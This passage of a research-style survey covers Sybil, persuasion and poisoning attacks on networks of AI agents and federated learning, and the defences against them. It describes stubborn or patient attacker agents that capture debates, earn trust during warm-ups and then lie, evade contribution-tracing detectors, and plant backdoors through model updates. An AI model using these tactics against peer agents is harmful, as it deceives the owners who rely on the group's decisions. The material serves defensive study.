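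Networks of AI agents are in an even weaker position, since two agents can be linked without their owners knowing each other. Buyl and colleagues found that a few turns of friendly conversation made language models easier to persuade. If agents formed trust links that easily, an attacker could create attack edges with almost no effort. Owners could require a long record of good dealings before accepting a link, which would at least make the attacker do useful work for each one.

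### Certificates, money and proof of a unique owner

A trusted authority could give each owner a single certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls this the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but notes that someone has to check by hand or in person that nobody registers twice. That is expensive in a large network. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

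An authority can certify an identifier without learning who owns it. Friedman and Resnick propose identifiers that each person can obtain only once for a given community. The applicant hides a new identifier in the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The authority checks who is applying and signs the envelope, which also signs the identifier inside. Other members can verify the signature, but the authority does not see which identifier it signed. It could still guess by watching for a new identifier soon after signing, so owners should wait a random time before using theirs.

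Ford and Strauss suggest replacing documents with gatherings, which they call pseudonym parties, where each person who attends receives one online identity. The method needs no file of names because a person can't be in two places at once, but everyone has to attend in person.

These methods establish that a person is unique, but the members of an agent network are programs, and one person may have good reasons to run twenty of them. A network could instead certify each owner and make all of that owner's agents share one vote or one amount of trust. This would deal with nodes 6 and 7 as well as nodes 8 to 20. But many owners are companies, and in many countries setting up another company costs little compared with what a successful fraud could earn. Owners could also sell or lend their certificates.

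Charging for identities avoids the need to know anyone, but Friedman and Resnick show why an entry fee works badly when some people are much richer than others. Suppose a poor player values money a hundred times as highly as a rich one. With α = 0.1, a poor player can expect to gain at most 10 points from taking part. Cheating once gains 1 point, so a fee must cost the rich player at least 1 point to deter him. The same fee costs the poor player at least 100 points, so he stays away.

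A deposit, or stake, is fairer to honest owners because they get it back. If votes count in proportion to stake, an attacker gains nothing by splitting a deposit among many identities. With 100 honest nodes that each deposit $1,000, an attacker needs $50,000 to hold a third of the total, whether he puts it behind one node or fifty. The network is therefore safe only if no attacker has both enough money and enough to gain from an attack.

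The threat of losing a stake is also a weaker deterrent against false claims than against conflicting votes. A network can confiscate the deposit of a node that signed two conflicting votes, because the signatures prove the offence. It is harder to punish a node for falsely claiming that version 2.4 is safe, because somebody would first have to establish that the claim was false and that the node knew it. The owners wanted trust weights because they couldn't settle such questions directly. Friedman and Resnick note that such deposits need a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

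### What happened to ratings under ERC-8004

The blockchain standard ERC-8004, which supports open agent networks, relies on none of these defences. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can rate it. An owner can get around this restriction by rating the agent from a new blockchain account.

Xiong and colleagues studied every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry stores individual ratings and can return their average. The standard warns users to choose whose ratings to include, and leaves more careful scoring to outside services. But the average of all ratings is easy to manipulate because a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9 out of 100, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

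Capping each rating at 100 would not help much. To raise an average from m to a target τ, an attacker needs about n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100, where n is the number of existing ratings. For the median agent, one such rating was enough to raise the average to 90. Submitting a rating cost $0.0027 on Base, the cheapest of the three chains. Among agents whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received about $0.70.

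To find reviewers with a common owner, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first money. A new account needs a small amount of the chain's currency before it can do anything. If account X first funded Y, and Y first funded Z, the researchers grouped all three. They also merged groups on different chains that shared an address, and they ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain. The table shows how many reviewers the method flagged and what was left after the researchers removed those reviewers' ratings.

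| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with any flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents had only flagged ratings. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, flagged reviewers had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed it on Base.

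Some groups of reviewers are hard to explain as independent customers. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through the same contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total.

Shared funding does not prove common ownership. Customers who withdraw money from the same exchange may receive it from the same account, and a company that helps people set up agents may fund all of them. The description of the method gives no false-alarm rate. The method can also miss attackers who fund each account from a different source, which would be easy to do once networks start to filter reviewers this way. The BNB Smart Chain percentage is based on only 76 reviewers, about 45 of whom were flagged.

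Coordination is not always an attempt to deceive. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no registration file. Nobody can contact these agents, so a higher score is of little use to them, and much of this activity looks like automatic bulk rating. The signs of targeted promotion are stronger on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that offered a service, and had raised the median score by 15.9 points among those that also had other ratings.

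Asking reviewers for proof of payment made no difference because nobody checked it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed such proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without it. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard verify payments, use medians or trimmed averages, and limit the combined influence of accounts with a common funder. Verifying payments would make each fake review cost money, although an attacker who pays their own agent gets most of it back.

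A separate count suggests there is little agent-to-agent trust to protect so far. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% of registered agents had never been rated. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, and agents rarely rated one another. OB-David cautions that agents may deal with one another outside the blockchain, which the count doesn't cover.

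The case is therefore strong evidence against counting ratings from free accounts, but it doesn't test the defences described above. The registry's average uses no pre-trusted nodes or trust links between reviewers, and it weights every rating equally.

### How many owners stood behind Moltbook's agents

In early 2026, the security company Wiz accessed a database that Moltbook had left exposed and found about 17,000 human owners behind some 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 per owner. This is better evidence of common ownership than shared funding, because the database recorded the owners directly.

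It is weaker evidence of an attack. The site invited people to register agents, and an average doesn't show whether most owners had dozens or a few had hundreds of thousands. Many of the registered agents may never have posted. But if a thousand agents on such a site agree that a package is safe, a reader can't tell whether they belong to a thousand owners or one. Moltbook's operator could have used its records to give each owner one vote, but the agents couldn't have done this because they had no access to those records.

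## Whether deliberation and earned trust hold against a stubborn or patient attacker

An attacker with only one identity can still try to persuade the other nodes. Language models can give reasons for their claims, so if node 5 explains what the hidden script does, node 4 may drop its answer of "safe". But node 6 can also give reasons, and it can keep repeating them without changing its answer.

Language models usually deliberate through multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers the question alone. In every later round, it reads the other agents' latest answers and reasons, then answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the group adopts the most common answer.

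### What discussion adds to a vote

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reported an early test in which groups of debating agents did better than a single model on six tasks. This advantage may come from discussion that corrects mistakes, or simply from having several answers to vote on.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects in *Debate or Vote*. They gave seven tests to groups of five copies of a small model and took a vote before and after the debate. The table shows average accuracy in per cent when every agent read all the others' answers.

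| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Voting alone did better than debate for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But for Qwen, the gap between voting and two rounds of debate came from one test, simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting and debate had almost the same average.

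Choi and colleagues explain the result by modeling each agent as an urn of balls. Suppose an agent's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent is right with probability 0.6. It sees five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. If all five agents are equally likely to be right, an average of three new balls will be for the right answer, so the expected proportion stays at 0.6. Discussion may make a particular group more or less accurate, but average accuracy stays the same.

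This model treats a message only as a vote, so a good argument has no more effect than a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows, for example, that the expected proportion of balls for the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right. An attacker can exploit that rule by claiming to be certain, as one did against CP-WBFT.

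Results also vary between models. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, two rounds of debate lowered Llama's accuracy on that test from 78.0% to 72.7% but raised Qwen's from 83.0% to 85.7%.

In the urn model, one attacker is enough to lower the expected proportion of right balls. If one of the five answers is always wrong, the other four add only 2.4 right balls on average, and the expected proportion falls from 0.60 to 0.54. It keeps falling in later rounds because the attacker never changes its answer.

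### Nodes that hold on to their starting beliefs

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied such attackers with a model of human discussion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It extends DeGroot's repeated averaging to nodes that stay attached to the belief they started with. In each round, node i's opinion becomes

bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ cᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

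Here sᵢ is the node's starting belief, bᵢ(t) is its opinion after t rounds, and cᵢⱼ is the trust weight it gives node j. The stubbornness γᵢ measures how strongly the starting belief pulls the node back. The resistance αᵢ measures how much of its latest opinion the node keeps when it hears from others. Both lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose node 5 has a stubbornness of 0.25 and a resistance of 0.5. Its starting belief then has a weight of 0.25, and its latest opinion and its peers' opinions have 0.375 each. If it starts with a probability of 0.8 that the package is unsafe, and its peers average 0.2, its next opinion is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.575. If the peers stay at 0.2, node 5 eventually settles at 0.44, which is 40% of its own starting belief plus 60% of their opinion. That 60% is its susceptibility, ψ:

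ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states the general result that opinions settle if chains of trust connect all the nodes and at least one node is stubborn. Each final opinion is then a weighted average of the starting beliefs, so an attacker's influence is the weight of its starting belief in those averages.

### How one unyielding node captures the others

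Nodes with no stubbornness follow DeGroot's rule, so a single node that never yields eventually brings them all to its belief. Suppose five honest nodes all start at 0.9, with a stubbornness of 0 and a resistance of 0.5. They are fully connected to one another and to an attacker that always says 0, and each gives all five of its peers a trust weight of 0.2. An honest node's next opinion is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.81

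Every round lowers the honest opinions by another 10%, so they fall to 0.31 after ten rounds and 0.11 after twenty, and they approach 0. The honest nodes can't stop this by agreeing with one another, because each has moved a little towards the attacker and nothing pulls it back.

Greater resistance only slows capture. When stubbornness is 0, the formula gives a susceptibility of 1 for any resistance below 1. Giving the attacker a lower trust weight doesn't prevent capture either, unless the weight is exactly zero. At a weight of 0.02, the honest nodes' opinions would fall by 1% a round and take 69 rounds to halve. That delay is useful if the owners stop the discussion after ten rounds, when the honest opinions would be at 0.81.

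### Why the attacker's position matters

If the honest nodes are stubborn to some degree, the attacker can't capture them completely. Abedini and colleagues calculate its share, which is the weight of its belief in the average final opinion of all N nodes, including the attacker. They compare three positions. At the hub of a star, the attacker is the only node that the others hear. In a fully connected network, every node hears every other. On a leaf of a star, only an honest hub hears the attacker directly. If c is the trust weight that an honest node gives the attacker when it hears it directly, the shares are:

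- Hub: 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N
- Fully connected: 1/N + cψ(N − 1) / [N(1 − ψ(1 − c))]
- Leaf: 1/N + cψ(1 + ψ(N − 2)) / [N(1 − ψ²(1 − c))]

With six nodes, a susceptibility of 0.6 and equal trust weights, c = 0.2. When the attacker is the hub, each honest node's final opinion is 40% its own starting belief and 60% the attacker's. The attacker's average share of the final opinions, including its own, is (5 × 0.6 + 1)/6 = 0.67.

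In the fully connected network, let x be the weight of the attacker's belief in each honest node's final opinion. An honest node gives the attacker a weight of 0.2 and its honest peers a combined weight of 0.8, and those peers' opinions already contain the attacker's belief with weight x. Therefore x = 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8x), which gives x = 0.23 and a share of 0.36.

An attacker on a leaf can influence the other leaves only through the hub, which passes on just part of that influence. The attacker's belief makes up 17% of the hub's final opinion and 10% of each honest leaf's, so its overall share is 0.26.

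The attacker's belief outweighs all the others combined when its share is above one half. With six nodes, an attacker at the hub passes that threshold whenever susceptibility is above 0.4, however little the others trust it. At a susceptibility of 0.6, an attacker in the fully connected network would need a trust weight above 0.44, and one on a leaf would need 0.97.

Adding honest nodes with equal trust weights reduces the attacker's share towards zero if the network is fully connected or the attacker is on a leaf, but the share never falls below 0.6 if the attacker is at the hub. If the attacker can keep its trust weight at 0.2 as the network grows, perhaps by being more persuasive, its share in the fully connected network falls only to 0.23.

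### Tests with six language models

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller Mistral model. The agents discussed 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 about which software tool to use for a task. The researchers prompted the attacker to keep defending a random wrong answer. In each of ten rounds, every agent reported a probability for each option. The researchers fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen formula to these reported opinions afterwards; the agents did not use it.

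The formula fit closely, with an R² (1 is a perfect match) that ranged across models and tests from 0.851 for the Mistral model to 0.982 for Gemini. When the researchers fitted the formula to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, R² ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Those last rounds were fairly easy to predict because opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds. A good fit also shows only that the formula describes how opinions move, not why a model finds an argument convincing.

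Abedini and colleagues measured the harm by the attack success rate, the share of honest agents' initially correct answers that had become wrong by the last round. They counted only questions that all the honest agents got right at the end of a discussion without an attacker. With six agents, the average rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in the fully connected network and 0.24 with the attacker on a leaf.

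These rates look similar to the shares of 0.67, 0.36 and 0.26 in the worked example, but a share is the attacker's weight in an average opinion, while the success rate measures how many answers changed. If every honest agent started out certain of the right answer and had a susceptibility of 0.6, a hub attacker would leave each with a probability of 0.6 on the wrong answer, so all would change their answers. In the fully connected network, each would put a probability of only 0.23 on the wrong answer, so none would change. Here the formula correctly predicts only the order of the three positions.

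A star is about as vulnerable as a fully connected network when the attacker's place in it is random. In a six-node star, the attacker then has a one in six chance of being the hub, and its expected success rate is about 0.31, slightly less than the 0.33 in the fully connected network. A star is much more dangerous when the attacker can choose its place, or when the other agents accept its offer to coordinate the discussion.

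### The cost of making nodes more stubborn

Prompts that made honest agents more stubborn and persuasive generally reduced the attacker's success, though they helped the small Mistral model only a little. Increasing the network from four to eight agents also helped, but much less against a hub attacker.

Stubbornness can also protect against errors that no attacker planned. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models distort beliefs when they exchange them as text. For example, GPT models made beliefs more extreme in both directions, and a Llama model shifted them all downwards. In groups with no attachment to their starting beliefs, uneven distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Groups of the same models with some attachment to their starting beliefs moved much less.

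However, a stubborn node is also slower to correct its own mistakes. Suppose node 4 starts with a probability of 0.1 that version 2.4 is unsafe, and its peers correctly settle on 0.9. With a susceptibility of 0.6, node 4 ends at 0.58 and changes its answer to "unsafe". With a susceptibility of 0.3, it ends at 0.34 and still says "safe". The same reduction in susceptibility would have cut the hub attacker's share from 0.67 to 0.42.

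Owners would therefore prefer nodes to listen to reliable peers and ignore the attacker, which means giving different peers different trust weights.

### Earning trust before the attack

Abedini and colleagues tested such weights in a network whose owner gave the agents questions with known answers. The owner scored the answer that each agent gave before any discussion. It then attached the resulting trust weight to each agent's messages, and the prompt told the receivers to treat these weights as the main factor in their decision. The researchers compared three defences:

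- Warm-up: the agents first answer ten questions, and each agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy. An agent with eight right answers gets 0.8² = 0.64. The weights then stay fixed.
- Sparse updates: every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner adjusts the weights after a random 20% of the questions in the main test.
- Both: the warm-up sets the starting weights, and the sparse updates then adjust them.

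A patient attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying when the main test begins. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the three positions and both question sets. The first three columns of results are for an attacker who lies from the start.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Sparse updates | Warm-up, patient attacker | Both, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
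| Mistral-3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Both defences worked well against the impatient attacker, except that sparse updates made MiniMax more vulnerable. Against the patient attacker, however, frozen trust weights were far worse than no defence. The patient attacker's success rate against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.09 without any defence and 0.95 with frozen weights. The 0.95 is an average over three attacker positions, so the rate must have been above 0.8 even when the attacker was on a leaf.

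That increase is surprisingly large. An attacker with ten right answers gets a trust weight of 1. If the honest agents each got eight right, an honest agent in the fully connected network would have four honest peers with a combined weight of 2.56, so a weighted vote should still have gone against the attacker. The agents seem to have deferred to the most trusted peer instead of adding up the weights.

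Sparse updates repaired most of the damage and brought the rate for GPT-OSS-120B down to 0.15, but three of the five models (GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax) remained more vulnerable than with no defence. The comparison is fair even though the attacker in the first column was not patient, because good behaviour during a warm-up doesn't help an attacker if nobody keeps trust scores.

Updates also take time to catch an attacker. If the owner checks a random fifth of the questions, an attacker that starts lying answers four on average before one is checked. That may be acceptable in a long series of small decisions, but one of the four questions could be whether to install version 2.4.

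These results come from a setting that favours the defence, because a central owner knew the right answers and set everyone's trust weights. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the open network they set out to study. Independent owners would have to rely on dealings whose outcomes they can check themselves. The tests were harsher than real life in one respect, since the attacker knew when the warm-up ended. But an attacker could tell the truth on all routine questions and lie only about the one decision it cares about, which the researchers leave for future work.

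### Alternating good and bad conduct

If the owners keep updating trust weights, a patient attacker can cheat until its trust falls, behave well until its trust recovers, and then cheat again. Researchers who study sensor networks and file sharing call this an on-off attack.

A forgetting factor, as in the beta reputation system, gives older behaviour less weight, which helps an attacker regain trust. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) found that a scheme that reacts quickly to an attack stops counting it just as quickly. It proposes giving good behaviour very little weight after a period of bad behaviour.

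Keeping old records without forgetting can fail too. In a simulation in *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), an attacker reached a trust score of 0.82 after five good tasks and then gave false feedback. Its score dropped quickly but was back at 0.80 after four more tasks. With a forgetting factor and a circuit-breaker rule triggered by the false feedback, the score recovered slowly.

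In all these remedies, trust falls faster than it rises. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) defines resistance to on-off attacks as lowering a node's trust more for bad uploads than the same number of good ones would raise it. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) also increases the penalty as the number of bad dealings grows.

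Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, worked out a rule of this kind in 2005. It combines a node's latest rating R with its average past rating H:

trust = 0.2R + 0.8H + g(R − H)

In one of the simulations, g was 0.05 when a node's behaviour improved and 0.2 when it got worse. With these values, a node with a perfect history that cheats throughout one period falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A node that has always cheated and then behaves perfectly for one period rises only from 0 to 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

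The system also has to remember bad behaviour for long enough. Srivatsa and colleagues simulated an attacker that switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods. They measured how far, on average, its good behaviour exceeded the trust it received, with a larger gap being worse for the attacker. With memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods, the gaps were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02, although the longest memory also gave history more weight in the formula. An attacker that knows the length of the memory can time its switches to minimise this gap.

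A long memory can take little storage. Srivatsa and colleagues keep recent periods separate but combine older ones into averages over 2, 4, 8 and more periods, so that eight numbers cover roughly the last 256 periods. They also suggest weighting each period by the inverse of its rating, which makes bad periods count more. Ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, average 0.63 without the weighting and 0.25 with it. An attacker can still wait until its past behavior drops out of the memory, however long that memory is.

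Harsh penalties also hurt honest nodes that make mistakes. If a good answer adds 0.02 to a node's trust and a bad one subtracts 0.2, an attacker must give ten good answers for every lie to keep its trust steady. But an honest node that is wrong more than one time in eleven will lose trust over time. This would rarely matter for servers that send the wrong file 5% of the time, but language models often make more mistakes than that on hard questions. For honest nodes that are right 80% of the time to keep their trust, the penalty could be at most four times the reward. An attacker could then lie on one question in five and choose which one.

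Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) try to distinguish temporary errors from malice disguised as error in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*. This is hardest when an attacker lies no more often than honest nodes make mistakes. Such an attacker differs from an honest node in which questions it gets wrong, and a single trust score doesn't record that.

### Tracing each node's contribution to the decision

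An attacker cannot save up trust if the defence doesn't use past behaviour. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, look for attackers separately on each question by tracing how the group reached its decision:

1. A separate language model compares each message with the receiver's next message. It gives a rating of 1 if the receiver agreed or built on it, −1 if the receiver contradicted it, and 0 if it had little effect.
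2. In the last round, each node scores 1 if its answer matches the group's decision and −1 if it doesn't.
3. The method works backwards one round at a time. A node's score in a round is the average, over all its receivers, of the message's rating multiplied by the receiver's score in the next round.
4. It averages each node's scores over all rounds and compares them. If a node's score differs from the others' by an average of at least 1.5, the method removes that node's messages.

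Suppose four honest nodes and one attacker talk for two rounds, and the honest nodes reject the attacker's answer. Each honest node scores 1 in both rounds and the attacker scores −1. The attacker's score differs from every honest node's score by 2, so the method removes the attacker's messages.

The method is weaker when the attack succeeds quickly. If all four honest nodes switch to the attacker's answer in the second round, they score −1 for their original answers and 1 for their final ones, an average of 0. The attacker scores 1 in both rounds, so the difference is only 1 and the method misses the attacker. In a four-round discussion where the honest nodes switch only in the last round, the difference reaches 1.5.

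An attack cut the accuracy of a group of five GPT-4o agents on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 88.4% to 76.3%. Tracing contributions raised it to 85.4%, compared with 83.7% for the best rival defence. A single GPT-4o agent scored 83.3%, slightly below the protected group but well above the unprotected group under attack. Tracing added about 10% to the time each task took.

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers that knew the scoring method and sometimes gave correct answers to avoid detection. The method identified these attackers in 81% to 82% of cases, compared with 91% to 93% for ordinary attackers. The group's accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points, partly because the method also removed honest agents that the attackers had misled.

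The method depends heavily on its threshold. At 1.7 instead of 1.5, it caught attackers only 47% of the time. At 1.3, it caught them 96% of the time, but it also cut off useful messages, and the group's accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. The researchers chose 1.5 because it worked best in these tests, so another network might need a different value.

Independent owners would also have to let one party see all messages and agree on which language model should rate the messages. An attacker that could change some of the ratings lowered accuracy by only about 2 points in the tests, but an attacker that controlled the rating model could decide whose messages the method removes.

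## Whether robust aggregation stops poisoned updates, memories and messages

Nodes can also share what they have learned without stating any claims. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train one diagnostic model without sharing their patients' records. A server sends each hospital the current model. The hospital trains it on its own records and returns an update, which lists the changes it would make to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and starts the next round. An attacker who controls one hospital can poison the model through that hospital's updates. Nobody can fact-check a list of parameter changes, so the defences compare each update with the others or with a trusted example.

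### How far one extreme update can move the result

Suppose five nodes propose to change one parameter by 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. The mean and the median are both 1.0. If an attacker controls the last node and sends −100 instead, the mean drops to −19.3, but the median drops only to 0.9. Sending −1,000,000 would lower the mean much further but leave the median at 0.9.

The server can take the median of each parameter separately. It can also take a trimmed mean of each parameter, which drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, much as W-MSR filters numerical claims. With f = 1, the trimmed mean drops −100 and 1.2 and gives 0.83.

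Krum, a rule from 2017, compares whole updates. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score. In the example, n − f − 2 = 2. The update of 1.0 has its two nearest neighbours at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, so its score is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, the lowest of the five. The attacker's update has a score of over 20,000.

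Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3 nodes, or seven for f = 2, so it compares every update with at least f + 1 others. An attacker's node has at most f − 1 accomplices, so at least two of the updates compared with its own come from honest nodes. The attacker therefore can't get a low score just by having all his nodes send the same update.

Krum favours updates that resemble others, whereas FoolsGold, from 2020, penalises them. It does so because, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, honest nodes with different data send varied updates, while identities that serve one attacker tend to push the model the same way. FoolsGold adds up each node's updates over all rounds and measures how closely the totals of any two nodes point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. In simplified form, a node's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other node, so two identities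 with a similarity of 0.95 get 0.05 each. A lone attacker whose updates resemble no other node's therefore keeps its weight, and two honest hospitals with similar patients may lose theirs.

*FLTrust* (2020) uses a trusted example. The server collects a small clean dataset and computes its own update from it in every round. Node i's update then gets the weight

Sᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the angle between that update and the server's. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, so that a node gains nothing by sending large numbers, and then takes the weighted average.

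Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Node A sends (4, 3), also of length 5, and node B sends (120, −50), of length 130.

- A's weight is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.
- B's weight is (3 × 120 − 4 × 50) / (5 × 130) = 0.25.

Rescaling shrinks B's update to (4.6, −1.9). With 80% of the weight on A and 20% on B, the result is (4.1, 2.0), whereas a plain average would have given (62, −23.5). An update directly opposite to the server's, such as (−3, −4), would get zero weight.

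An attacker can't build up trust over time under FLTrust, because the weight depends only on the current update. But somebody has to supply the clean dataset, and everyone else has to accept it. EigenTrust has the same problem with its pre-trusted nodes.

### Small shifts and unusual hospitals

Attackers who can estimate how much honest updates vary can stay within that range and push in the same direction every round. In the five-node example, the four honest values have a mean of 0.925 and a median of 0.95. An attacker's value of 0.8 looks less suspicious than the honest 0.6, and the trimmed mean drops the 0.6 and keeps the 0.8. The attack lowers the mean by 0.025 and the median by 0.05. These shifts are small, but they can add up because training may take hundreds of rounds.

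An attacker can do more damage when the honest nodes differ more. Zhang and colleagues tried a within-range attack on a model that recognises handwritten digits. Accuracy across all the defences averaged 88.7% when the nodes had similar data and 31.6% when their data differed.

Differences between honest nodes cause a second problem, because a hospital with unusual patients sends unusual updates. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the effect using simple linear models and real medical data from four heart hospitals, six regions with breast cancer patients, and six centres that photograph skin lesions. Even without an attacker, the median gave the smallest heart hospital, which had 30 patients in the training data, only half the influence of an equal share. It did the same to the largest skin-lesion centre, which held 53.4% of the images. The filter penalised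 whichever hospital was least typical, regardless of its size.

Robust aggregation had mixed effects on accuracy. With no attacker present, the median scored 72.8% on the heart data, slightly more than the plain average's 70.9%. On the skin images, the plain average scored 49.6%, the median 44.3% and Krum, which uses only one hospital's update per round, 23.2%. But accuracy on the smallest skin centre's own images rose from 76.6% under the plain average to 91.3% under the geometric median.

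The median can also do worse than the plain average under attack. In the heart data, when an attacker stayed one standard deviation from the honest average, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 percentage points under the median but was hardly affected under plain averaging.

### Where the defences stood in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 15 attacks and 17 defences. The table shows average percentage accuracy on handwritten digits under attacks on the updates, for nodes that send an update after every training step. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 96.9% when nodes held similar data and 93.7% when they held different data.

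| Rule | Nodes have similar data | Nodes have different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 |
| FoolsGold | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 |

When the nodes' data differed, Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. FLTrust did best, but its clean dataset came from the same distribution as the nodes' data, which is a large advantage. FoolsGold also did well, but its accuracy on nodes with differing data fell to 41.5% when they trained for several steps before each update.

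High accuracy can also hide a targeted attack. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Across targeted attacks like this on the same digits, the median kept accuracy at 90.1%, but the attacker still got his chosen result 42.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% under FLTrust.

Accuracy also depends on the attackers' share of the network. In *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), FoolsGold, the geometric median and the plain average all stayed above 98% accuracy on handwritten digits with 20% to 30% attackers. At 40%, they scored about 94%, 88% and 93% respectively. At 45% to 50%, FoolsGold was below 77% and the geometric median was at 70.9%, while the plain average scored 81.2%. The paper proposes a rival method, and it left out Krum because one wrong choice of update could bring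 accuracy close to zero.

Krum does well in some settings, however. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested two coordinated attackers among six nodes. The trimmed mean had a prediction error of 84.0, the median 37.3 and Krum 20.8, even though Krum's guarantee requires at least seven nodes to tolerate two attackers. The trimmed mean probably failed because it dropped only one value from each end, which left one attacker's value in the average. Dropping two from each end would have made it identical to the median.

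Someone therefore has to guess f before the attack. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) compared setting f to the true number of attackers with setting it to the largest possible number, such as 6 out of 13. Krum and the trimmed mean gave poor results under some attacks. Given only the maximum, the paper's own rule did about as well as any of the rules did with the true number.

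Malkani's hospitals are closer to a small network of independent owners. The table shows how many points each kind of rule lost when one hospital attacked, averaged over the attacks and the attacking hospitals.

| Data | Attackers | Plain average | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1 of 4 | 6.6 | 6.0 to 8.4 |
| Breast cancer | 1 of 6 | 8.8 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Skin lesions | 1 of 6 | 9.4 | 2.2 to 5.5 |

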